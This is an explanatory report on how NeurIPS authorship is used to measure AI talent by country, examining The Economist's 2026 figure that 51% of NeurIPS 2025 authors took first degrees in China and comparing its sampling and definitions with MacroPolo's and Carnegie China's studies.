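# The Economist's 2026 analysis of where NeurIPS authors began their careers, and conference authorship as a measure of AI talent

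## What The Economist counted at NeurIPS 2025

On 25 March 2026 The Economist published "China is winning the AI talent race", an analysis of where leading AI researchers went to university. Its main figure comes from the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest AI research conference, where 51% of authors had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. The share with a first degree from the United States fell from 20% to 12% over the same period.

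The comparison with 2019 builds on work by MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute that traced the education and employers of NeurIPS authors for 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took over the project.

### The conference and its papers

NeurIPS is an annual conference that dates from 1987. Machine learning conferences fill much of the role that journals fill in other sciences, and a paper that NeurIPS accepts counts as a peer-reviewed publication. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* lists subjects ranging from deep learning and optimization to neuroscience, climate science and the social effects of machine learning.

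Under the same call, authors had to register an abstract by 11 May 2025 and upload the full paper, with at most nine pages of main text, by 15 May. They left their names off the paper so that reviewers would not know whose work they were judging, and the reviewers were also anonymous to them. Reviewers wrote assessments and gave scores, which authors then had a week to read and answer, without revising the paper. Decisions went out in September.

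Reviewers only advise the area chairs, researchers who each oversee a batch of papers and recommend decisions. Senior area chairs rank above them, and the program chairs run the process. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs. The program chairs often followed an area chair who argued for a paper that reviewers disliked, and they rejected some papers with high scores after an area chair found a serious flaw.

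The main track, which takes most of the research papers, received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025. The chairs accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52%. Most accepted papers become posters, printed summaries that an author explains to visitors in a large hall. A spotlight is a poster that the chairs single out as notable, and an oral is a talk to an audience. When the decisions came out, a forum user called root reported 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*. A later tally in *nips statistics*, a table on the conference-data website Paper Copilot, has ten fewer posters and five fewer spotlights, for a total of 5,275. Withdrawals after acceptance would explain the difference. The Economist's analysis gives authors equal weight whether their paper was a poster, a spotlight or an oral.

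NeurIPS has grown so fast that a country's share of authors can fall while its number of authors rises. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), so the main track of 2025 was 3.7 times as large. If the average number of authors per paper had stayed the same, the number with a Chinese first degree would have grown to about six and a half times its 2019 level. The number with an American first degree would have slightly more than doubled. Their share still fell from 20% to 12% because other countries, above all China, added authors faster.

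### Why Carnegie China has a higher total

Carnegie China published its own study of NeurIPS 2025, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, on 23 September 2026. In it, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang report 25,677 authors and 5,823 papers, 533 more papers than the main track accepted.

The extra papers probably came from the conference's two smaller tracks. One, Datasets and Benchmarks, is for papers that offer data for training models or tests for measuring them. The other, new in 2025, is for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. Both tracks were part of the main conference's poster sessions. The position track accepted 40 of the 496 papers it considered, according to NeurIPS's review of the pilot year (2025). NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports 1,995 submissions to the other track but not the number accepted,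 which can be worked out by subtraction.

| Track | Papers considered | Papers accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| Datasets and Benchmarks | 1,995 | 493 (by subtraction) | 24.7% |
| Position papers | 496 | 40 | 8% |
| Carnegie China's total | | 5,823 | |

A rate of 24.7% is to be expected, because the datasets chairs accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024 and aimed to bring their standards even closer to the main track's in 2025. The match makes it very likely that Carnegie China added the three tracks together and that this explains the 533 papers, but it does not prove it.

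This makes the population slightly different from that of earlier years. The datasets track began in 2021, so the 2019 conference had none of these papers. The track existed in 2022, but MacroPolo's total for that year, 2,671 papers, equals Paper Copilot's count for the main track alone. The effect on national shares is small because the additional papers make up only 9% of Carnegie China's total. Even if the Chinese-educated share among their authors differed by ten points from the main track's, the overall share would shift by about one point.

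Author counts also need careful reading, because one person can write several papers. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts affiliations on main-track papers by country, with 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States. Its eight largest countries add up to 26,167, more than Carnegie China's total for the whole conference, although Paper Copilot covers fewer papers. A researcher with three papers, or with posts at two institutions, probably appears several times in Paper Copilot's figures and once in Carnegie China's. A country whose researchers publish many papers each will therefore look larger in Paper Copilot's figures.

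### What the words mean

The Economist wrote about researchers who "presented" papers at NeurIPS and who "began their careers" in China. Both phrases are shorthand and can mislead.

Here, everyone named as an author of a paper counts as having "presented" it, including people who never spoke about it in public or travelled to the conference. Most papers have several authors. NeurIPS recorded about 26,382 registrants for 2025, which happens to be close to the number of authors, but that figure covers anyone who signed up, with or without a paper. Under NeurIPS's 2025 rules, teams could not add or remove authors after the abstract deadline in May, four months before they learned whether their papers had been accepted. After that deadline, they could change only the order of the names.

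Researchers "began a career" in China if they took their undergraduate degree there, regardless of where they first worked. Many have not yet had a first job. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, against around 30% in the West, according to *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, a report on the article in the London business newspaper City AM. A doctoral student in California with a bachelor's degree from Shanghai counts as having begun in China, and so does a professor who graduated in Shanghai and moved to California thirty years ago.

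Researchers who use this measure usually define an author's origin as the country of their first degree, regardless of citizenship or place of birth. Two careers described in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, illustrate this. Kaiming He, who led the work on a type of neural network that most current AI models draw on, is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but his origin is China because he first studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, grew up in Sichuan, but her origin is the United States because she took her first degree at Princeton. Ma and Yang's study for the Carnegie Endowment likewise defines researchers of Chinese origin as those with an undergraduate degree from China.

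An author's workplace is the country of the institution where they work or study when the paper appears. Including students matters because many authors are doctoral students. A student in Beijing is counted in China, and a Chinese student at Stanford is counted in the United States, whatever they plan to do after graduation.

### Three questions, three sets of data

The 51% figure covers only where NeurIPS authors studied. The Economist also asked where authors work and where first authors work. The three results are based on different data and are not interchangeable.

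Education is the hardest of these to establish. Papers list their authors' current institutions but not their degrees, so someone has to find a CV, personal website or professional profile for each name. Doing this for more than 25,000 names takes a lot of work, and The Economist used a sample of authors.

China's lead is much smaller when researchers are counted by where they work. City AM reports that The Economist found around 37% of top AI researchers are now based in China. If this figure covers the same authors as the 51% with a first degree from China, the 14-point gap is a net outflow. It equals the share with a Chinese first degree who work abroad, minus the share with a foreign first degree who work in China. Treating the 51% as the share of leading research done in China overstates that share by more than a third.

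The Economist also ranked countries by first authors, using a method that doesn't require CVs. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the banking group MUFG, includes the ranking for 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2025. It lists Paper Copilot as a source and notes that country means the first author's working location. The first author of a machine-learning paper has usually done most of the work. Counting only first authors gives every paper equal weight, however many authors it has, but leaves out supervisors and other collaborators. The ranking also doesn't show where anyone studied.

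A hypothetical paper with four authors shows how much the answers can differ. The first author is a doctoral student at Stanford with a first degree from Tsinghua. Two more are students at Tsinghua who also took their first degrees there, and the last is a Stanford professor with an American first degree. The paper adds three authors to China's count and one to America's by origin, but two to each by workplace. In the ranking of first authors, it counts as an American paper.

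On the page for the article's audio version, *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* (2026), The Economist also states that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. This comparison uses figures from Digital Science, a company that sells research data, and concerns the size of the whole field, whereas the NeurIPS figures cover a selective part of it.

The Economist concluded from these counts that China is winning the race for AI talent and that, in the words of the audio page, its "lead over the West is set to expand". The magazine added two caveats, both about who has reason to publish at NeurIPS.

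## How the MacroPolo talent tracker worked in 2019 and 2022

The Economist calculated its 2025 figures with the method MacroPolo had used for 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo arrived at that method after several trials with earlier conferences. The method's rules for sampling authors and assigning them to countries affect every later figure in the series, in some cases by several percentage points.

### The 2018 forerunner

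MacroPolo published two studies of NeurIPS 2018, covering different groups of authors. For one study, the analyst Joy Dantong Ma looked up all 113 people who wrote the 30 papers accepted as orals. MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* reports that 68 of them, or 60%, worked at American institutions, but only 29% had earned their first degree in the United States. Ten of the 113 were Chinese; nine were already in America, and the tenth was about to start graduate school there.

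The other accepted papers had 3,824 authors. MacroPolo picked out the 1,087 with Chinese surnames, drew 69 of them at random and searched for their education and employers. From this sample, MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) estimates that 955 of the 3,824 authors, a quarter of the total, were Chinese-born.

An estimate of 955 out of 1,087 means that about 61 of the 69 people were Chinese-born. MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points, which is about right for that proportion. The study also found that 59% of the Chinese-born authors worked at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones. The margin for those figures is wider, at about 12 points, because they are based on only about 61 people.

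Surnames were a shortcut that could work for China but not for most other countries. MacroPolo also defined origin differently from the later definition, using the location of an author's high school if it could find one and otherwise that of the first degree. This probably made little difference to the result. MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019), which covered 15,616 authors over a decade of conferences, counted researchers as Chinese if their first degree was from China, and they again made up about a quarter of the most recent authors. They made up about 18% over the whole decade, so China's share was already rising before 2019, the first year in The Economist's comparison.

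### From a sample of papers to national shares

For the 2019 conference, MacroPolo's Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee sampled papers instead of surnames, which let them cover every country. They released the result as the Global AI Talent Tracker in June 2020. NeurIPS received 6,614 papers from 15,920 researchers in 2019, according to the tracker's text quoted in *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021).

Sheehan and Banerjee drew 175 papers at random from the more than 1,400 that NeurIPS accepted, about one in eight, and included everyone named on them. This is a cluster sample, because it draws whole groups of people instead of individuals. A chart note in the New York Times's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* (2020) gives the number of authors as 671, and Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) gives it as 675, a difference too small to matter.

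They then looked up where each author had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and was working (Paulson Institute, 2020). The records described people's situation in the first quarter of 2020, so an author who changed jobs soon after the December conference could appear under the new employer.

Once each degree and job has been assigned to a country, a country's origin share is the number of authors who earned their first degree there divided by the total number of authors. Some authors' first degrees can't be traced, and the shares depend on whether the total includes those authors. In 2018 MacroPolo left them out, including some with Chinese surnames who worked at Chinese institutions.

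The published figures suggest that MacroPolo also left authors whose first degree it could not find out of its 2019 percentages. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 29% of authors were of Chinese origin and that 56% of those, exactly 100 people, were at American institutions. If the percentages covered all 675 authors, that number would be about 110. The figures agree if the percentages cover only about 615 authors, which would leave 60 with unknown first degrees. The true Chinese share would then have been 35% if all 60 had studied in China and 26% if none had. I inferred this from rounded numbers, and some form of weighting could also explain the mismatch. Either way, the uncertainty is much smaller than the rise that followed.

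MacroPolo ranked universities and companies by a fractional count of authors, according to notes in *Regional Dives*, a supplement to the 2022 edition. Each paper is worth one point, which its authors share, so a paper with two authors from Google and two from Tsinghua earns each institution half a point. Without this rule, a paper with 20 authors would count five times as much as a paper with four. The national shares, by contrast, appear to count every author once, so papers with long author lists have more influence on them.

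The 2022 edition followed the same design, using a random sample of authors from a conference that had nearly doubled in size. MacroPolo warned that its results for small countries and regions were based on few people. The sample had fewer than 35 authors from the entire Middle East. In the same supplement, MacroPolo stated that Japan had lost 85% of its top-tier talent since 2019, but that figure may well reflect only a handful of researchers.

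### What changed between 2019 and 2022

The table gives the shares MacroPolo found. The workplace figures are taken from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the figures for American and South Korean origin from Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
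| First degree from South Korea | 2% | 2% |
| Working or studying at a US institution | 59% | 42% |
| Working or studying at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain an 18-point rise in the Chinese-origin share. If the 2019 authors had been a simple random sample, the margin of error on the 29% would be about 3.4 points. Co-authors often come from the same university, which makes the real margin wider, but even double that would be far less than 18 points. The fall in the American share from 20% to 18% is small enough to be sampling error.

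When the 2022 results came out, The New York Times reported that China had "eclipsed" the United States by some metrics as the biggest producer of AI talent, in an article carried by WRAL TechWire as *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* On this measure, China had already led by nine points in 2019.

Where authors worked changed about as much as where they came from. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working at American institutions fell by 17 percentage points and the share at Chinese institutions rose by 17. But the conference was growing. If papers had the same average number of authors in both years, the number at American institutions still grew by about a third, and the number at Chinese institutions grew almost fivefold.

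American institutions also came to depend more on people educated in China. In 2019, 31% of their NeurIPS authors had an American first degree and 27% a Chinese one, with India and Europe at 11% each. By 2022 the Chinese share had risen to 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. MacroPolo puts the Chinese and American shares together at 75%, which leaves 37% with American degrees. Most of the increase in Chinese-educated authors occurred in China, but some occurred in the United States.

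Authors as a whole had become less mobile by 2022, when 42% worked outside the country of their first degree. MacroPolo describes this as a drop of 13 points, which implies 55% for 2019, but its first edition reported 53%. MacroPolo must have revised some of its 2019 data or changed how it calculated the figure, so a difference of a point or two between editions is not good evidence of a real change.

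Carnegie China's continuation of the tracker also has slightly different numbers for 2022. Damien Ma, who had worked on the original, and Binyi Yang put the Chinese-origin share at 57% in 2025, up 11 points from 2022, which implies 46% for 2022 rather than MacroPolo's 47%. They call their study version 3.0. A website that carries MacroPolo's old articles has a different "Version 3.0", titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which does not continue the series. It covers three conferences, where MacroPolo used only NeurIPS, and its results contradict those MacroPolo published.

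### Headquarters or location

MacroPolo did not always use the same rule to assign a country to researchers who worked in one country for a company based in another. In 2018 it used the country of the employer's headquarters, so it counted everyone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing as American. It counted universities and companies with headquarters in Hong Kong as Chinese.

In 2019 the tracker used both rules. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) goes by headquarters, according to a note, in its chart of where researchers at American institutions had studied, but by where the person was in its chart of where Chinese-educated researchers had ended up. The New York Times chart also went by where researchers lived.

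Kaiming He's best-known work, a neural network design called ResNet, came from the Beijing laboratory and had four authors (MacroPolo, 2019). If ResNet had been a NeurIPS paper, a sample might have contained its four authors, ten researchers at American universities and six at Chinese universities. Counting by headquarters would give the United States 14 of the 20 authors and China six, or 70% against 30%, while counting the same 20 people by location would give each country ten.

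The headquarters rule lowers Europe's share more than China's. Google owns DeepMind in London and has a research laboratory in Zurich, and MacroPolo notes that most top-tier researchers in Europe outside universities work for American companies. MacroPolo wrote in 2020 that American institutions "employ" nearly 60% of top-tier researchers, against 10.2% for Europe. The wording suggests that these figures count researchers by where their employer is headquartered. If so, some of the 59% counted for the United States worked in London or Zurich.

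The rule can also raise China's share. By location, 34% of the Chinese-educated authors in the 2019 sample were in China, but Sheehan and Zhuang report that 37% were at Chinese institutions. Based on the Microsoft example, one would expect the institutional figure to be lower. However, Chinese companies also have laboratories abroad, and the treatment of Hong Kong may have added a few people. The sample had fewer than 200 Chinese-educated authors, so the three-point difference is about half a dozen researchers.

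Different rules may also explain a larger disagreement about 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang put 42% of authors at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones, a 14-point lead for America. In the Carnegie Endowment study, Ma and Yang give 46% for the United States and 27% for China, a 19-point lead. Classifying institutions by headquarters instead of location would raise the American figure and lower the Chinese one, which would fit the difference. But Ma and Yang describe their figures as shares "working in" each country, which suggests they went by location, so corrections to the data are at least as likely an explanation.

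The rule used to classify employers does not affect the rise from 29% to 47%, because that figure is based on where authors earned their first degrees. It does affect The Economist's finding that 37% of authors now work in "Chinese organisations", and comparing that share with a figure for people located in China may mean comparing two different groups.

### The elite tier

MacroPolo calls researchers with accepted papers the "top ~20%" of AI researchers, a label based on the conference's acceptance rate for papers. It reports separate results for a "top ~2%", which it calls the most elite. In the 2018 study, the elite were those with papers accepted as orals, and the later group's size is consistent with the same definition. NeurIPS (2022) lists 184 main-track orals, and Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2022 Venue Overview* counts 10,411 submissions, so 1.8% of submissions became orals.

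In 2022, 57% of this elite worked in the United States, slightly less than in 2019, according to a summary of the tracker in EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*. The American share of all authors was only 42% or 46%, and had fallen by at least 13 points since 2019. Until 2022, then, China's gains had greatly reduced America's share of all authors with accepted papers but had barely reduced its share of those the conference rated highest.

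Chinese researchers were also scarcer on the top papers in the earlier data. MacroPolo cites a count by Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, which found that 14% of authors on the 2017 orals were of Chinese origin and 1% worked at Chinese institutions. In 2018 the figures were 9% and zero, while a quarter of authors on other papers were Chinese-born. These shares can change a lot from year to year because the groups are small. The 2018 orals had 113 authors on just 30 papers, so one more paper by a Chinese team of four would have raised the Chinese share from 9% to 12%.

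## How the 2025 authors were sampled, and how exact the 51% is

The 51% comes from a sample of almost 4,000 NeurIPS authors and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Carnegie China later traced more than 10,000 authors from the same conference and put the Chinese share at 57%. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The choice between the two figures affects how fast China's share appears to have grown since 2022.

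### Six hundred papers

For *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026), The Economist drew 600 accepted papers at random and identified the degrees of everyone named on them using "a mixture of AI and manual search".

The 2025 sample of 600 papers is 11% of the main track, about the same proportion as MacroPolo sampled for 2019, but it has about six times as many authors. Most of the increase comes from the growth of the conference, though papers also had more authors, about 6.7 each in the 2025 sample compared with just under four in the 2019 one.

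Sampling papers instead of people favors prolific authors. Someone with three accepted papers is about three times as likely to be in the sample as someone with one, and many people at NeurIPS have several. The Carnegie Endowment study found 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers, or 4.4 per paper. If the study counted each person once and author lists averaged 6.7 names, authors averaged about 1.5 papers each.

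The Economist does not disclose how many authors' degrees it failed to find or how it treated those authors. The missing degrees could affect the 51% more than sampling error does. If the search failed for 10% of authors and the magazine left them out, the 51% would describe only the other 90%. The share among all sampled authors could then be anywhere from 46%, if none of the missing authors had studied in China, to 56%, if all of them had.

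The article also gives no error rate for the AI search. Many Chinese researchers share the same romanised name, so a search engine or a language model can easily attach the wrong CV to an author. A person checking the matches would catch some of these mistakes by comparing co-authors and research topics, but the magazine doesn't say how many of the matches people checked.

It is also unclear which papers were eligible. The article mentions more than 21,000 submissions, which fits the main track. But the country totals in The Economist's separate ranking of first authors add up to 5,763, more than the 5,290 papers the main track accepted. The ranking therefore probably includes papers on datasets and benchmarks. The sample may include them too, though they would barely change the national shares.

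### Why the margin is three points

The article reports no margin of error, but one can be estimated. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin on a share p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.51 and n = 4,000, the margin is 1.5 percentage points.

That would be too optimistic here, because co-authors often work in the same laboratory and studied in the same country. The seventh name on a paper from Tsinghua therefore adds much less information than a name from elsewhere in the conference. How much less depends on the correlation between co-authors' origins. A correlation of 0 means that co-authors are no more likely to share an origin than any two people at NeurIPS, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone on a paper has the same origin.

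The design effect measures how much this clustering inflates the variance of the estimate. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of authors per paper and ρ is the correlation. With m = 6.7 and ρ = 0.5, it is 3.85. Dividing 4,000 by 3.85 gives an effective sample of about 1,040, meaning that the clustered authors are only as informative as that many people chosen independently.

| Assumed correlation | Chance that a Chinese-educated author's co-author also studied in China | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin on the 51% |
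|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 1.0 | 4,000 | ±1.5 points |
| 0.3 | 66% | 2.7 | 1,480 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 76% | 3.8 | 1,040 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.7 | 85% | 5.0 | 810 | ±3.5 points |
| 1 | 100% | 6.7 | 600 | ±4.0 points |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but other results in the article support it. The Economist found that 68% of Chinese-educated authors work in China, 37% of all authors work for Chinese organisations, and 35% of authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree. Together these figures imply that roughly 94% of authors in China, and about 16% of those outside both China and the United States, have a Chinese first degree. If every paper came from a single country and co-authors within a country were otherwise unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.45. Collaboration across borders would lower it, while teams built around one university or one professor's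 former students would raise it.

Author lists vary in length, and a few very long ones make a sample less precise. If the standard deviation of their length is 60% of the average, the margin of error grows from 3.0 to about 3.5 points. But the magazine sampled a sizeable part of the conference, which brings the margin back down to about 3.3.

Sampling error alone therefore gives a plausible range of about 48% to 54%, so The Economist's sample alone does not establish that most authors in 2025 were educated in China. The online article's wording, "half did", suits the precision of the data better than 51%.

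The rise since 2019 is much more certain. The same calculation for the 2019 sample, with 175 papers and a correlation of 0.5, gives a margin of about five points on the 29%. The increase to 51% is 22 points with a margin of about six, so it could be anywhere from 16 to 28 points. The eight-point fall in the American share, with a margin of about five, is also too large to be due to chance, though its exact size is quite uncertain.

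### Ten thousand self-reported careers

Carnegie China instead found degrees through OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers keep a profile with their education and jobs. In *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, Stan (2026) reports that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang took career histories from these profiles, processed them with AI coding tools and had people check the results.

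The final sample was 10,280 researchers, about 40% of all authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Of these, 5,903 (57.4%) had a first degree from China, according to *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), an account of the study in the Korean newspaper Herald Economy. Another 13.3% had a first degree from the United States, 6.4% from Europe, 5.7% from South Korea and 4% from India.

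Profiles are less likely than web searches to confuse two people with the same name, because each author's profile is attached to the paper. Researchers also know where they studied, and few have any reason to misstate it. If the 10,280 were a random selection of authors, random error would be less than one percentage point.

According to Herald Economy, the study covers only authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories are both known. It therefore leaves out researchers who listed only a current job, or a doctorate but no bachelor's degree. If Ma and Yang applied the rule strictly, they also excluded people who went straight from a first degree to a company, and authors who were still undergraduates. In The Economist's chart of the 2019 data, 9% of authors had no postgraduate degree, so this group may not be negligible.

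The Carnegie Endowment study changed how people were selected, though it describes its method as the same as in earlier editions apart from the AI tools and a much larger sample. MacroPolo drew its sample before looking for degrees, so a missing degree left a visible gap in the data. Carnegie China included people because their histories were available. If Chinese graduates fill in their profiles more completely than others, the Chinese share will be too high, and adding more profiles of the same kind will not correct it.

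### Explaining the six points

| | The Economist | Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|
| People | Almost 4,000 | 10,280 |
| Selection | Everyone on 600 random papers | Authors with a full known history |
| Source of degrees | AI and manual search | OpenReview profiles |
| First degree from China | 51% | 57.4% |
| First degree from the United States | 12% | 13.3% |
| All others | 37% | 29.3% |

The gap in the Chinese share is 6.4 points. Even with the smaller sample's wider margin of 3.3 points, random error would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. If the correlation between co-authors were 1, the maximum, random error would produce it about once in 500 times. The two American figures differ by only 1.3 points, which chance could easily produce.

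One possible cause is the treatment of missing degrees. If The Economist could not trace the degrees of 10% of its authors but still counted them in the total, its 51% would be a share of everyone in the sample. Among authors with a known degree, the Chinese share would be 51 ÷ 0.9, or 57%, and the American share 12 ÷ 0.9, or 13%. Both figures match Carnegie China's results.

This arithmetic doesn't establish the cause. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because 10% was chosen to close the Chinese gap and the American gap is too small to be a good test. The calculation also assumes that the missing authors resemble the others. The true share would be 59% if 80% of the missing authors had studied in China, and 53% if only 20% had.

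There is some evidence against this explanation too. MacroPolo appears to have left untraced authors out of its 2019 percentages, and a faithful replication would have done the same. In The Economist's chart for that year, first degrees from the United States, China and other countries add up to 100%, with no category for unknown degrees. Untraced people could still have been counted under other countries, but nothing in the article suggests it.

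Comparing authors in the United States also gives the idea little support. The Economist found that about 35% of them had a first degree from China and about 35% had one from America. Carnegie China's counts, as reported by Herald Economy, give 36% for China and 35% for America. If a tenth of the magazine's US-based authors had been untraced but still counted, Carnegie China should have found about 39% for both groups. This is only mild evidence, because the magazine's figures for this smaller group have a margin of error of around five points.

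Carnegie China's incomplete coverage is at least as good an explanation. Its study leaves out 15,397 authors. If 47% of them had a Chinese first degree, the share for the whole conference would be 51%, the same as The Economist's figure. That would require a difference of only about 11 points between the authors with full histories and the rest.

Authors who were dropped for incomplete histories do seem to differ from the rest in where they work. In The Economist's ranking of first authors, which doesn't require data on degrees and covers nearly every paper, 37% were in China, 31% in the United States and 31% elsewhere. In Carnegie China's sample, only 25% worked outside China and the United States. Europe excluding Britain accounts for 12% of the first authors but 7% of Carnegie China's sample. First authors are an imperfect guide to authors in general, but a shortfall this large suggests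 that many researchers in Europe were dropped because their histories were incomplete.

Correcting for this lowers the 57% to about 55%. In Carnegie China's data, about 97% of authors working in China have a Chinese first degree, compared with 36% of those in the United States and 23% of those elsewhere. The corrected figure weights these three groups by the first authors' locations instead of by their size in the sample. This removes nearly half of the gap with The Economist's 51%, leaving a little under four points, only slightly more than that figure's margin of error.

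The Economist's sample gives extra weight to prolific authors, which could account for some of the rest. For this to explain the whole gap, Chinese-educated authors would need to have about 23% fewer accepted papers each than other authors. That difference seems too large, but they plausibly do have fewer. China's AI researchers are more often students, and a student usually has fewer papers a year than a professor who supervises a large group.

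A figure in the low or mid-50s fits the evidence best. The Economist has the better sampling design, because it chose authors before knowing whether it could find their degrees. Carnegie China probably has the more accurate record for each person. The Economist could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how many authors it failed to trace. Carnegie China could do the same by comparing the workplaces of its 10,280 authors with those of the other 15,397, since papers list an affiliation for every author.

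### Four points or eleven since 2022

In July 2026 two charts spread widely on the Chinese internet. One ranked countries by where NeurIPS first authors worked in 2025, and the other showed that 47% of top AI researchers had a first degree from China. *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, traces the second chart to MacroPolo. The 47% is from the 2022 conference, so people were comparing where 2025 authors worked with where 2022 authors took their first degrees.

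The Economist's 51% implies a rise from that 47% of four points in three years. Carnegie China reports a rise of 11 points, from 46.3% to 57.4%. The starting figures account for less than one point of the difference between these rises, and the rest comes from the unexplained gap between the two 2025 figures.

A rise of four points is too small for these samples to measure well. Herald Economy counts 1,460 Chinese-educated authors in the 2022 sample, which at 46.3% implies about 3,150 authors in total. If their papers were clustered like those of 2025, the 2022 share has a margin of error of about three points. The increase to 51% would then have a margin of four to five points, so China's share may hardly have changed.

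Carnegie China's rise is well beyond sampling error, but part of it may come from the new way of selecting authors. If incomplete profiles added three points to the 2025 share and none to the 2022 share, the real increase was about eight points. If instead the magazine kept untraced authors in its total and MacroPolo did not, the increase was about ten points, and comparing 51% with 47% understates it by more than half.

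Carnegie China's 2022 figures for other countries differ more from MacroPolo's original ones. It puts the American share at 19.8%, compared with MacroPolo's 18%, and South Korea's at 4.8%, compared with 2%. Rounding can't explain either difference, so it is safer to compare Carnegie China's 57.4% with its own 46.3% than with MacroPolo's 47%.

The United States' share fell by a similar amount in both studies, six points in The Economist's figures and six and a half in Carnegie China's. The studies differ on the combined share of all countries other than China and the United States, which rose from 35% to 37% in The Economist's figures but fell from 34% to 29% in Carnegie China's. In Carnegie China's data, India's share fell from 6.2% to 4% and Europe's from 7.2% to 6.4%. If researchers in Europe were more likely to be missing in 2025, some of that decline is an artefact of the profiles.

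China's share grew more slowly after 2022 than before on either set of figures. It rose by about six percentage points a year between 2019 and 2022. From 2022 to 2025, it rose by just over one point a year according to The Economist and just under four according to Carnegie China. The conference doubled in size over those three years, so the number of Chinese-educated authors roughly doubled even on The Economist's figures.

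## What a first degree shows, and which universities lead

The Economist and Carnegie China disagree about the size of China's share, but both assign researchers to the country where they earned their first degree. Citizenship or birthplace would be closer to what most people mean by "Chinese researchers", but academics rarely publish either, while their CVs or personal websites usually list their degrees.

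A first degree also comes before most migration. Most of the foreign-educated researchers at American institutions in 2019 had first arrived for graduate school, according to MacroPolo. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 724 graduate students and only 65 undergraduates from China in autumn 2025, according to its *Student Body Composition* (2025). Sorting authors by where they earned their doctorates would therefore count many people who grew up and studied in China as American. In MacroPolo's 2018 sample, nearly 60% of the Chinese authors had gone to graduate school in the United States and 35% in China.

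For questions about education, a first degree can be more useful than nationality, because it shows which country's universities prepared someone for research. It doesn't account for anything that came later, including a doctorate.

MacroPolo (2019) called the country of a researcher's first degree "a close proxy" for national origin, while Sheehan and Zhuang, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), called it "a rough proxy".

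### Whom the measure misplaces

Chinese citizens who take their first degree abroad count towards other countries, which lowers China's share. MacroPolo acknowledged this in 2019 and expected the effect to be slight. At MIT, 65 undergraduates, or 1.4% of the total, are from China, though other American universities may well admit more. Of all authors, 12% have an American first degree. If a tenth of them were Chinese citizens, counting by citizenship would add 1.2 percentage points to China's share. Chinese citizens with first degrees from Britain, Canada or Australia would add a little more.

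Foreigners who took their first degree in China raise the Chinese share. There are probably few of them, since China has had trouble attracting foreign researchers despite large grants and a new visa for scientists. If 2% of the authors with a Chinese first degree were foreigners, excluding them would lower the share by about one percentage point.

The Economist does not say whether it treats a degree from the University of Hong Kong as Chinese, but its ranking of first authors suggests that it does. The ranking lists 47 countries, without Hong Kong, and they account for all but 60 of the conference's papers. Hong Kong's universities almost certainly had more than 60, so most of their papers are probably in China's total. Taiwan is also missing from the ranking, although MacroPolo listed it separately from China in 2022.

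Counting Hong Kong as part of China raises the Chinese share, and the effect can be large when the share is based on where authors work. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes an analysis of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference. Among the 50 institutions that contributed most, mainland China accounted for about 44% and Hong Kong for 7.7%, together just over half.

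The effect on first degrees should be smaller, because many researchers in Hong Kong studied on the mainland first. Kaiming He, for example, went from Tsinghua to a doctorate in Hong Kong. If Hong Kong's graduates made up 1% of NeurIPS authors, leaving them out would lower The Economist's figure from 51% to 50%.

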